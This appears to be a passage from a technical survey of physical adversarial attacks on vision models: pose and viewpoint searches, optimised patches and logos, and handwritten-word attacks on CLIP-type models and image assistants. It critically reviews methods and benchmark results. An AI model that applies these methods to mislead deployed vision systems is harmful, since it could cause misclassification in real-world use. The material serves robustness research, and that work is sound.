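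where $f$ now stands for the model's scores and the loss $\mathcal L$ is a number that rises as those scores move away from the correct label $y$.

Most of the difficulty is in $R$, because the search needs many pictures of the object in poses that nobody has photographed. Researchers first made these pictures from ready-made 3D models, then from scenes reconstructed from many photographs, and most recently from a single photograph. Attackers now need much less source material, but software has to generate more of each picture, so it is harder to tell whether a vision model fails because of the pose or because of flaws in the generated picture.

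### 3D models in a renderer

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about a hundred 3D models of vehicles and street objects and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class. They searched over six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, and kept the texture and a plain-coloured background fixed.

The simplest search they used draws poses at random. Another estimates a gradient by moving each pose parameter $w_i$ slightly in both directions:

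$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_i}\approx\frac{\mathcal L(w_i+h/2)-\mathcal L(w_i-h/2)}{h}$$

with $h=0.001$. Alcorn and colleagues wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, which makes nine numbers in total, so one step of the search takes 18 renders. They also tried a differentiable renderer, but it was far slower and its pictures looked worse.

The target was the conventional classifier Inception-v3. Over random poses, its median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09%. In the most sensitive cases, turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose caused an error. Across all 30 objects, the random search produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels, each with a probability of at least 70%. An attacker who can only move an object may therefore be able to choose among many wrong labels.

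The 3.09% must partly reflect the objects' distance from the camera. The random poses included distant objects, which appear small, and Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among close ones. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 97% of rotations fool the classifier. I found no repeat of this test on a recent CLIP-type model.

The artificial look of the pictures is unlikely to explain the result. Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object from 36 ordinary positions, and Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of these renders, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. They had used this check to choose the 30 object models, so the comparison favours the renders somewhat. The scenes are unrealistic, however, such as a bus floating upside down in front of a blank wall.

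They also report that of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, 99.9% fooled AlexNet, an older classifier, and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, a system that locates objects in a picture. These transfer rates depend partly on how often each model fails on random poses. If ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of them, then about 97% of Inception-v3's failures would transfer even if the two models' errors were unrelated.

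### Scenes rebuilt from many photographs

Few attackers have a detailed 3D model of the object in front of them, but most can walk around it with a phone. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for adversarial viewpoints in scenes reconstructed from such photographs. The reconstruction is a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small neural network trained on pictures of one scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour $c$ and a density, from which the renderer computes an opacity $\alpha$. The colour of a pixel is a weighted sum over points along the ray that leaves the camera through it:

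$$\hat C=\sum_{m}T_m\,\alpha_m\,c_m,\qquad T_m=\prod_{j<m}(1-\alpha_j)$$

$T_m$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $m$. If a ray crosses some haze with an opacity of 0.2 and then meets a solid stool, the pixel's color is 20% haze and 80% stool. A NeRF can place haze in air that is empty in the real room where the photographs don't cover the scene, and a search for viewpoints that fool the model may well end up in those places.

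*ViewFool* therefore doesn't look for one perfect viewpoint. It looks for a whole distribution of them, $p(v)$, where $v$ holds the camera's three angles and three position values. An error that persists over a range of viewpoints is less likely to come from one badly reconstructed spot, and nobody can put a real camera at exactly the computed position anyway. The objective is

$$\max_{p(v)}\ \mathbb E_{v\sim p}\big[\mathcal L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p)$$

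The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is. Without this term, the distribution would shrink to a single point. The search improves $p$ by drawing a batch of viewpoints, rendering them and shifting $p$ towards those with the highest loss. This needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, although an object may have several separate groups of viewpoints that fool the model. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced GMVFool, which uses a mixture distribution with several peaks and a faster kind of NeRF. The camera could circle the object fully, with narrower limits on the other two angles. The time per object on one graphics processor fell from 8 hours to 3 minutes. Most of the saving probably comes from the faster NeRF, since GMVFool with a single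 peak is otherwise nearly the same search as ViewFool.

Attack success rates against four conventional classifiers, counted over views drawn from the learned distributions, were as follows:

| Classifier | Random search | ViewFool | GMVFool, one peak | GMVFool, five peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
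| Swin-B | 19.9% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 70.2% |

Extra peaks hardly changed the success rate but made the views found much more varied. Swin-B failed on a fifth of randomly chosen views, compared with nearly three quarters of views in the regions the search found.

### CLIP-type models on adversarial viewpoints

Both methods left behind a set of test images. ImageNet-V, from ViewFool, has roughly 10,000 pictures. ImageNet-V+, from GMVFool, has about 100,000 pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, ran several CLIP-type models on both sets and on ImageNet-100, which contains ordinary photographs:

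| Model | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77.5% | 44.5% | 27.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.1% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.8% | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.5% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% |

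The larger encoders, ViT-L/14, did better than the smaller ones. Accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of the other results in the table. For example, at the smaller size, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP were equally accurate on ImageNet-100, but MetaCLIP was 7 points more accurate on ImageNet-V. The two differ mainly in their training pictures, which may explain the advantage.

The paper doesn't make clear which labels the models could choose from. It says that the class names follow CLIP's conventions, but doesn't give the number of candidates for any of the three sets. ImageNet-V+ has 100 classes, and the objects behind ImageNet-V belong to 85. If the models chose among 100 labels for the photographs and all 1,000 for the adversarial views, the longer list would account for part of the drop. Using the same list throughout seems more likely, but the figures are still safer for comparing models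 within a column than for measuring the effect of viewpoint alone. On ImageNet-V+, the right label was among OpenCLIP ViT-B/32's top five for 63.2% of images, so in many of its errors the right label ranked second to fifth.

The earlier GMVFool paper gives slightly different numbers for the same model, 72.7% on photographs and 29.2% on ImageNet-V+ for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which suggests that the wording or the labels changed between the two studies. In it, Ruan and colleagues also tested models on ordinary renders of the same synthetic objects, seen from many positions above the ground, a comparison that the later paper lacks. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy was 76.9% on photographs, 66.6% on ordinary renders and 38.0% on adversarial views. Switching from photographs to renders, with some variety in viewpoint, therefore lowered accuracy by 10 points, and choosing the worst viewpoints lowered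 it by another 29. The largest version of BLIP-2, a related model for images and text, did better on the ordinary renders than on photographs, at 83.8% against 77.4%, but fell to 57.9% on the adversarial views.

This is good evidence that viewpoint causes most of the loss in accuracy, though some of the second drop may come from the NeRF, which can add blur that the ordinary renders don't have. Oddly, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 2.5% on ImageNet-V+, while every other version scored at least 29%, and the paper does not explain why.

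GMVFool searched for these viewpoints against ViT-B/16, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so every CLIP-type score above is a transfer result. An attacker who can query the CLIP-type model itself should be able to lower its accuracy further.

### From one photograph to a new pose

Shouwei Ruan, the first author of the GMVFool and Omniview-Tuning papers, also led the work on AdvDreamer, which does attack CLIP-type models directly. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, start from one ordinary photograph and describe the object's new pose by six numbers:

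$$\Theta=(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\Delta_x,\Delta_y,s)$$

The search varies six numbers: yaw, pitch, roll, a sideways shift, a vertical shift, and a scale factor used in place of distance from the camera. Each has an upper and lower limit, meant to keep the object recognisable to people.

Suppose the photograph shows a stool in a kitchen. A segmentation program first cuts out the stool, and an image generator paints over the hole, leaving a complete picture of the empty kitchen. AdvDreamer does this once. For each pose it wants to try, a second program, TripoSR, builds a 3D version of the stool from the cut-out and renders it with the chosen rotation, shift and scale. A third program, a diffusion model trained to insert objects into pictures, then puts the turned stool back into the kitchen and adds shadows. If $X_f$ is the cut-out object and $X_b$ the background, the new picture is

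$$X'=\mathcal C\big(\mathcal R(X_f,\Theta),\,X_b\big)$$

with $\mathcal R$ for the reconstruction and rendering and $\mathcal C$ for the recomposition.

Every stage involves guesswork. The photograph doesn't show the back of the stool or the underside of its seat, so TripoSR generates them based on other objects in its training data. The diffusion model may redraw the stool's surface when blending the stool into the scene. Ruan and colleagues found that a search without safeguards often led to misshapen objects and physically impossible scenes, which easily lower a classifier's score.

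As a safeguard, the search is supposed to prefer pictures that a naturalness model scores highly. The model gives each picture two scores on a five-point scale, one for how real it looks and one for whether the scene is physically plausible. It was trained on 120,000 generated pictures that GPT-4o had scored and volunteers had then checked.

The objective printed in the paper does the opposite. It reads

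$$\max_{p(\Theta)}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{\text{ISP}}(X')+\mathcal L_{\text{Nat}}(X')\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{Nat}}=-\tfrac12\big(\text{Score}_R+\text{Score}_P\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{ISP}}$ measures how badly the model does. A convincing picture with scores of 4 and 4 gets $\mathcal L_{\text{Nat}}=-4$, while a grotesque one with 1 and 1 gets $-1$. Since $-1$ is the larger number, maximising this sum would reward the grotesque picture. The minus sign is almost certainly a slip, and the intended objective adds the average score instead of subtracting it. Adding the naturalness model raised the two scores of the final pictures from 1.60 and 1.39 to 2.52 and 2.57, so the program that Ruan and colleagues ran must have had the sign right.

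### What the loss rewards

$\mathcal L_{\text{ISP}}$, the inverse semantic probability loss, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The probability comes from the softmax given earlier, but the paper prints it without the temperature:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ISP}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}}\approx\log N-(s_t-\bar s)$$

Here $s_t$ is the similarity with the correct label, $s_j$ is the similarity with label $j$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all $N$ labels. The approximation holds because the similarities are close together, so the loss mainly pushes the correct label's similarity down towards the average. With 1,000 labels, the wrong label with the highest similarity contributes only about a thousandth of that average, although fooling the model only requires that label's similarity to exceed the correct label's.

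The difference can change which pose the search prefers. Take two invented poses of a stool, with only three labels:

| | Stool | Drum | Bicycle | Loss without temperature | Loss with $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose A | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.200 | 1.092 | 2.13 |
| Pose B | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 1.095 | 0.79 |

Only Pose A fools the model, which answers "drum" instead of "stool". Without a temperature, the loss is still slightly higher for Pose B, because the score for "stool" is closer to the average score there. With CLIP's usual temperature, the loss is clearly higher for Pose A.

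Ruan and colleagues' comparison of losses fits this reading. When they replaced their loss with one based directly on the match between the image and its text, OpenCLIP's accuracy at the end of the search was 22.9% instead of 17.4%. Such a modest difference would be expected if both losses do roughly the same thing. The comparison does not include a loss aimed at the closest rival. If the program really leaves out the temperature, a better loss might lower accuracy further, and the published results would understate what a pose attack can do.

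### One step of the search

Gradients are hard to compute through a chain of image generators, so AdvDreamer uses covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only a score for each picture. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the six pose values. In each round, it draws a batch of candidates from it, selects the best, moves the centre to their average and adjusts the spread.

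In an invented example only the yaw can change, within 60 degrees to either side. The search works with an unlimited number $z$ and converts it to an angle by $60\tanh(z)$, which never leaves that range. The centre starts at $z=0$, and the first batch has six candidates:

| Candidate | $z$ | Yaw | $\mathcal L_{\text{ISP}}$ | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −43° | 6.80 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −23° | 6.76 | 4.0 |
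| 3 | −0.1 | −6° | 6.74 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 12° | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 28° | 6.79 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 40° | 6.82 | 3.0 |

Candidates 6, 1 and 5 have the highest loss. Candidate 1 looks unnatural, perhaps because TripoSR got the left side of the stool wrong, so the search drops it and keeps the other two. The new centre is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.65, or a yaw of 34 degrees.

The spread changes as well. If the variance was 0.36 and the survivors have a weight of 0.2, the new variance is

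$$0.8\times0.36+0.2\times\frac{0.5^2+0.8^2}{2}=0.377$$

The variance grows a little because both surviving candidates were far from the old centre, which suggests that poses further out may be worth trying. With six pose values, the variance becomes a 6 by 6 covariance matrix, which can record, for instance, that more yaw works best with more pitch. The full method adds a term for the direction of recent steps and adapts the overall step size.

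AdvDreamer keeps the ten candidates with the highest loss and then the five most natural of those. Ranking in two stages prevents naturalness from outweighing the loss, as it would in the printed objective, where naturalness scores vary by whole points and the loss only by hundredths. A run takes 15 rounds by default, about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

### Results on 300 photographs

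Ruan and colleagues chose 300 ImageNet photographs of clearly visible objects from 30 categories. They compared the originals with versions in random poses, in poses drawn from the learned distribution, and in the pose at the centre of that distribution. For the random poses and the poses drawn from the distribution, they averaged the results over ten versions of each photograph.

| Model | Untouched | Random poses | Learned distribution | Centre |
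|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.4% | 61.7% | 50.9% | 15.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |

OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 gets about 70% on ImageNet as a whole, so the 98.0% here reflects the choice of easy photographs and perhaps a shorter list of labels at test time, though the search used all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

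OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 did only about 9 points worse on typical poses from the learned distribution than on random poses, but 45 points worse on the pose at the distribution's centre (last two columns). The search evidently finds a small region of very bad poses, but learns a distribution much wider than that region. A separate check on five photographs supports this interpretation, since widening the distribution further made the attack less successful. An attacker would therefore have to place the object quite precisely to get the full effect.

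When the search targeted each model directly, ViT-G/14 ended up at almost the same accuracy as ViT-B/16, although it has 2.5 billion parameters, 17 times as many. Larger models did better on ImageNet-V+, but those images were made to fool a different model. Greater size seems to help a model resist poses found on another model, but not poses found by searching against the model itself.

The table doesn't show how much CMA-ES improves on trying many random poses and keeping the worst, because the random column gives average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy. If a photograph's ten random poses failed independently, a model that is right 62.6% of the time would classify all ten correctly in only about 1% of cases. The real figure would be higher because failures cluster on certain objects, but a "worst of ten" or "worst of 150" column would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

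### Transfer to other models

The poses found on OpenCLIP also fooled models that had played no part in the search. All models in this table except BLIP-2 use a ViT-B/16 encoder:

| Target model | Untouched | Learned distribution | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (the surrogate) | 97.7% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 85.3% | 48.7% | 29.7% |
| MetaCLIP | 91.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% |
| SigLIP | 95.3% | 55.3% | 34.0% |
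| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |

SigLIP lost 61 points even though it was trained with a different objective. Its accuracy was nearly the same, 34.7%, when BLIP was the surrogate instead. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the captioned web photographs that all these models were trained on, which rarely show objects in such poses.

That explanation is plausible and fits the results on random poses in the previous section, but a badly generated picture would also fool every model at once. SigLIP's 55.3% on the learned distribution is almost the same as OpenCLIP's 54.0%, so there is no sign of a surrogate-specific effect there. At the centre, the two differ by 16 points, and this is the part of the attack that does depend on the surrogate. The paper doesn't give SigLIP's accuracy on random generated poses, so we can't tell how much the search itself reduced that accuracy.

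### Filming the adversarial poses

To test whether the poses work on real objects, Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 household and traffic objects and ran AdvDreamer on the photographs with OpenCLIP as the target. They then placed the objects in the poses it found and filmed them, collecting 3,807 video frames.

OpenCLIP correctly classified all 12 original photographs, none of the generated pictures, and 51.3% of the filmed poses. The attack therefore still works in real footage, but with about half the effect. Ruan and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to differences between generated and real pictures and to small variations in the camera's position. The first explanation implies that some of the generated pictures fooled OpenCLIP for reasons other than pose. The second makes sense if the worst poses occupy a small region.

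Frames from one video look much alike, so the test is effectively of 12 objects, with about 317 frames each. It also has no control in which the same objects are filmed in random poses, so it can't show how much the search added. On generated pictures, random poses alone lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's score by 35 points. If filmed random poses caused nearly as large a drop, most of the 49 points lost here would come from simply turning the object, and the search would have added little.

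The filmed frames are still the most convincing part of the study because they contain no invented surfaces or pasted shadows, and because the model had recognised every object in its normal position.

### How much of the loss comes from the generated pictures

As with ordinary renders, the obvious control is to put each photograph through the whole process at its original angle. No such control was found for AdvDreamer. Its baselines are the original photographs, which have not been through the process, and images in random poses, which have been through it but also show the object in a new pose.

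Random poses lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 35 points. That is a rough upper limit on the drop caused by generating a typical picture, and the actual drop is probably well below it, because turning the object also lowers accuracy. But a search favors pictures that raise the loss, not typical ones, so it will tend to pick a distorted stool over a tilted one if the distortion raises the loss more.

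The naturalness model reduces this but doesn't prevent it. When Ruan and colleagues removed the model, accuracy on the learned distribution fell from 54.0% to 48.6%, so at least some of the attack's strength without it came from unnatural-looking pictures. Even with the model, the final pictures from the learned distribution scored only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism and for plausibility. The pictures at the distribution's centre, which produced the 18.0% figure, have no separate scores.

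The 18.0% is therefore best read as the accuracy on the worst generated pictures. Pose contributed to that low score, but by an unknown amount. The renders behind ImageNet-V+ isolate the effect of viewpoint more cleanly, and there it caused most of CLIP's drop in accuracy. The filmed test suggests the same for AdvDreamer, though the drop was much smaller than in its headline result.

### Assistants and newer models

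AdvDreamer's pictures also lowered the accuracy of assistants that answer questions about images. With OpenAI's CLIP as the surrogate, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.3%. Random poses alone lowered it to 56.3%, so the search accounted for only 6 of the 25 points. For LLaVA-1.5, the search accounted for fewer than 3 of 15 points. Moving an object can also change the right answer to a question, such as one about what stands next to it. These results are therefore much weaker evidence for a deliberate attack than those for zero-shot classification.

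Ruan and colleagues collected 215 of their hardest pictures, some generated and some filmed, into a test called MM3DTBench, in which a model either chooses a description from a list or describes the object freely. They tested 13 assistants, all from 2024 or earlier. Most scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. No MM3DTBench scores were found for models released since 2025, and Gemini 1.5's gains on unusual poses in 2024 are a reason not to assume that newer models would score as low.

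No later pose or viewpoint attack on zero-shot classifiers was found either. The nearest recent work is *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), which tests 12 vision-language models on pairs of pictures in which an object has turned about its vertical axis. The models detected the rotation 87.8% of the time on average, and the best were almost perfect, but they were poor at estimating the angle. The models did not have to name the object, and the angles were not chosen to mislead them, so the test does not show whether an adversarial pose would still cause current models to name an object wrongly.

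## Patches and printed words on an object

An attacker can also put a sticker on an object without moving it. In the renderer, this corresponds to changing the texture $\tau$ in one small region and keeping the pose fixed. The sticker may carry a pattern computed to mislead the model or, against a CLIP-type model, just a word.

### The adversarial patch of 2017

Most earlier attacks were meant to be hard to see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that requirement. Their patch covers only part of a picture but may use any colours there at full contrast. It has to work in any picture and pull the model towards one chosen class, such as "toaster", whatever else is in view. The objective is

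$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the chosen class, $x$ is a photograph from a training set, $l$ is a random location, and $t$ is a random rotation and size. The operator $A$ applies $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into $x$ at $l$.

The search uses gradients, as it does for a texture, but over many photographs instead of one object. It maximises the average natural logarithm of the target label's probability, which favours patches that work in all the photographs. A patch that gives "toaster" a probability of 90% in one photograph and 0.1% in another has an average of −3.5, while a patch that gives it 30% in both scores higher, at −1.2.

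Brown and colleagues tested patches on five conventional ImageNet classifiers, using 400 random photographs for each patch size. The patches were far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% probability. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% probability. The same patch had some effect on a phone app that had not been used to create it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

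Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several things but has one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. A CLIP-type model condenses a whole picture into one vector, so a patch may affect it in a similar way.

### Patches against CLIP-type models

With a CLIP-type model, the attacker can aim at any piece of text. In Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, the targeted attack maximises

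$$\cos\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t_{\text{adv}})\big),\qquad x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, $\Delta$ the pattern and $m$ a mask that determines where the pattern replaces the photograph. The search learns the mask too, with a penalty on its size. Huang and colleagues computed their attacks on surrogates drawn from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP-type encoders. They report that the resulting patches transfer to other models and that larger pools help. On CLIP encoders fine-tuned to resist pixel-bounded attacks, patches also worked better than small changes to every pixel.

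*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates for four CLIP-type models. The researchers pasted a company logo onto a picture, kept its outline, and searched for the position, size and colours that would produce a chosen label. The search tries up to 4,000 designs per picture and needs only the model's scores. The table shows how often the model returned the chosen label, out of about 30, for ordinary visible-light pictures. The first four rows each cover a different dataset.

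| Model and pictures | Random patch | Optimised logo |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, COCO | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, RGBDT500 | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, LasHeR | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, CrowdHuman | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, mixed | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, mixed | 1.3% | 46.4% |
| EVA-CLIP g/14, mixed | 0.0% | 61.8% |

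The rates leave out pictures that already had the chosen label before the attack. They may understate how effective a logo can be in visible light, because each design also had to fool a second model on an infrared version of the scene.

In other ways the test was easy for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues made a new design for every picture, pasted it in digitally and scored it in that one view, so the results don't show whether a printed logo would still work when photographed. Some of the logos depict the chosen class, such as Evernote's elephant for "elephant" and Ferrari's horse for "horse". A random patch is a weak control for these logos. Testing each one in its original colours would show how much of the success came from the search and how much from adding a picture of the chosen class.

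### Words that match a label

A CLIP-type model compares a picture with the name of each class, whereas a conventional classifier has only a numbered output for each class. CLIP-type models are trained on pictures from the web, where signs, packaging and book covers often show the same words as the caption, so the image encoder learns to turn visible words into vectors similar to those of the corresponding text.

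The upright stool from the earlier example has similarities of 0.27 for "stool" and 0.25 for "drum". If an attacker sticks a note on it with "drum" written on it, and this raises the second similarity to 0.29 but leaves the first unchanged, the model classifies the stool as "drum" with a probability of 88%. The attacker doesn't need to compute anything, only to guess a word on the list of labels.

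OpenAI's own researchers demonstrated this in March 2021 with an apple and a handwritten note that said "iPod". CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) quotes the researchers' description of this behaviour as "reading first, looking later".

Days after OpenAI's demonstration, Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten class names onto the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the name was wrong, CLIP typically changed its answer to the name on the sticker. Correct names raised its accuracy on 10,000 pictures from 87.37% to 100%, so the ability that makes the attack possible is also useful when the words in a picture are correct.

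Fort argues that a handwritten name shouldn't count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense, and the definition used here also excludes it because nobody searched for it. He also altered a sticker's pixels to mislead CLIP on one picture, then moved the sticker to other pictures. In his two examples, CLIP predicted the true class again. This suggests that a logo designed for one picture may not work in another, and it shows why Brown and colleagues averaged over many pictures.

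Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with conventional classifiers on versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that contained misleading words. CLIP's accuracy was 34.74% lower on average, which supports the view that matching pictures to text creates this weakness.

### The attention heads that carry text

Research on CLIP's internals has traced part of this effect to particular components. A ViT encoder cuts the picture into square tiles, gives each tile a vector, and keeps one further vector, the class token, that collects information about the whole picture. In every layer, several attention heads move information between these vectors. If $V$ stands for all the vectors entering a layer with $H$ heads, the attention step turns them into

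$$V_{\text{new}}=V+W_1g_1+W_2g_2+\dots+W_Hg_H$$

where $g_1$ is what the first head has gathered, the matrix $W_1$ converts it into a change to the vectors, and the other heads work in the same way. Each head adds its own term, so a researcher can delete one term and see what happens to the predictions.

Iranmanesh and Liu describe earlier work, Dyslexify, that identified a small set of such heads in CLIP's later layers. These heads pass information from tiles that contain text to the class token, which the model then compares with the class names. If the word "drum" reaches the class token this way, it competes with the evidence for a stool.

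Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, masked CLIP's heads one at a time. On pictures with misleading text, some heads responded disproportionately to the text, and the researchers marked a head as critical if masking it changed accuracy by more than 15%. They found no similar pattern on difficult photographs without added text, and no sign that SigLIP 2 or BLIP-2 depended strongly on single heads. Masking a head is better evidence than a heat map of the regions a model attends to, because it tests whether the head affects the answer. But if two heads carry the same information, masking either one may change little, so SigLIP 2 could still have heads that carry information about text.

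### SCAM, a test with real notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how written words in real photographs affect vision models. Nine people used different phones and settings to photograph everyday objects, each with a handwritten note beside it. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words.

Each photograph also has two edited versions. In one, the researchers covered the writing with the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a computer font. The blank note is a good control because any loss of accuracy relative to it must come from the writing, not from an unfamiliar piece of paper in the scene.

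The zero-shot models chose between two labels, the object and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%. Across 99 models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word by 36. Results are below for some of these models and for three assistants that answered a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
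|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 99.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worse than guessing, so it usually chose the written word. SigLIP lost far less accuracy. MetaCLIP led OpenCLIP by almost 12 points on ImageNet-V's adversarial viewpoints but has practically no lead here, so resistance to odd viewpoints doesn't imply resistance to written words.

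The 26-point average drop includes 13 models trained on comparatively few pictures, whose accuracy hardly changed. Some of them already recognised the objects poorly, and they probably never learned to connect written words with their meaning. Without those 13, the average drop is about 30 points.

Training data made a large difference even between models of the same design. Accuracy with handwritten words ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% across ten ViT-B/16 encoders that the OpenCLIP team trained on different collections. An encoder trained on one unfiltered collection scored 88.7%, but the score was 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP was used to select the pictures that best matched their captions. CLIP gives a high score to a picture that contains the words of its caption, so this filtering may keep the examples that teach a new model to rely on text.

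The number of parameters had no clear effect on accuracy. Encoders with smaller tiles were generally less accurate, perhaps because they resolve letters better. Larger notes reduced accuracy more.

LLaVA 1.6 uses an OpenAI encoder that scored only 33.9% on its own. The combined model scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, even when that output matches the written word more closely than the object's name. No SCAM scores are known for SigLIP 2 or for assistants released in 2026.

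### SigLIP 2 and robust CLIP

Jia and colleagues did include SigLIP 2 in their own evaluation of 22 models. These also included standard CLIP, BLIP-2, and six versions of robust CLIP, whose image encoders have had extra training against pixel-bounded attacks. Classification used three kinds of difficult picture:

- photographs with misleading words, some from RTA-100, a set of 1,000 real photographs, and some with digitally added text
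- ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and people label correctly about 90% of the time
- generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day"

For the generated pictures, a genetic algorithm recombined the words of the prompts over eight generations and kept the prompts whose pictures most often fooled a classifier.

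Standard CLIP's accuracy on the generated animals was 38.25%. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below standard CLIP's scores. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every classification test. Jia and colleagues left BLIP-2 out of these tests because it isn't designed for zero-shot classification with prompts. When they used BLIP-2 to outline objects, added text had comparatively little effect, but the outlines were poor overall.

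Robust CLIP's results fit Huang and colleagues' finding about patches. Training against tiny changes spread over the whole picture doesn't prepare a model for a large change in one place. SigLIP 2's lead on words is also consistent with earlier results. In SCAM's two-label test, the SigLIP model in the table above scored 77.4% on RTA-100, against 36.9% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The evaluation doesn't test whether SigLIP 2 handles rotated objects better, because none of the three sets varies pose systematically.

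### A patch seen at an angle

A flat patch loses apparent area as it turns away from the camera. If a patch of width $w$ and height $h$ turns by an angle $\varphi$ about its vertical axis, its apparent height stays the same and its apparent width shrinks to $w\cos\varphi$. For a camera that isn't very close, the remaining area is

$$A(\varphi)=wh\cos\varphi$$

| Angle from the camera | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
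|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of area left | 100% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 34% | 17% |

Turning a patch moderately away from the camera shrinks its visible area only slightly, but between 60 and 80 degrees that area falls by two thirds. Past 90 degrees, the patch faces away from the camera. On a turntable, a patch on the side of an object is turned less than 60 degrees from the camera for a third of a full rotation and is out of sight for half of it. If the object can turn in any direction, the patch is within 60 degrees in a quarter of orientations.

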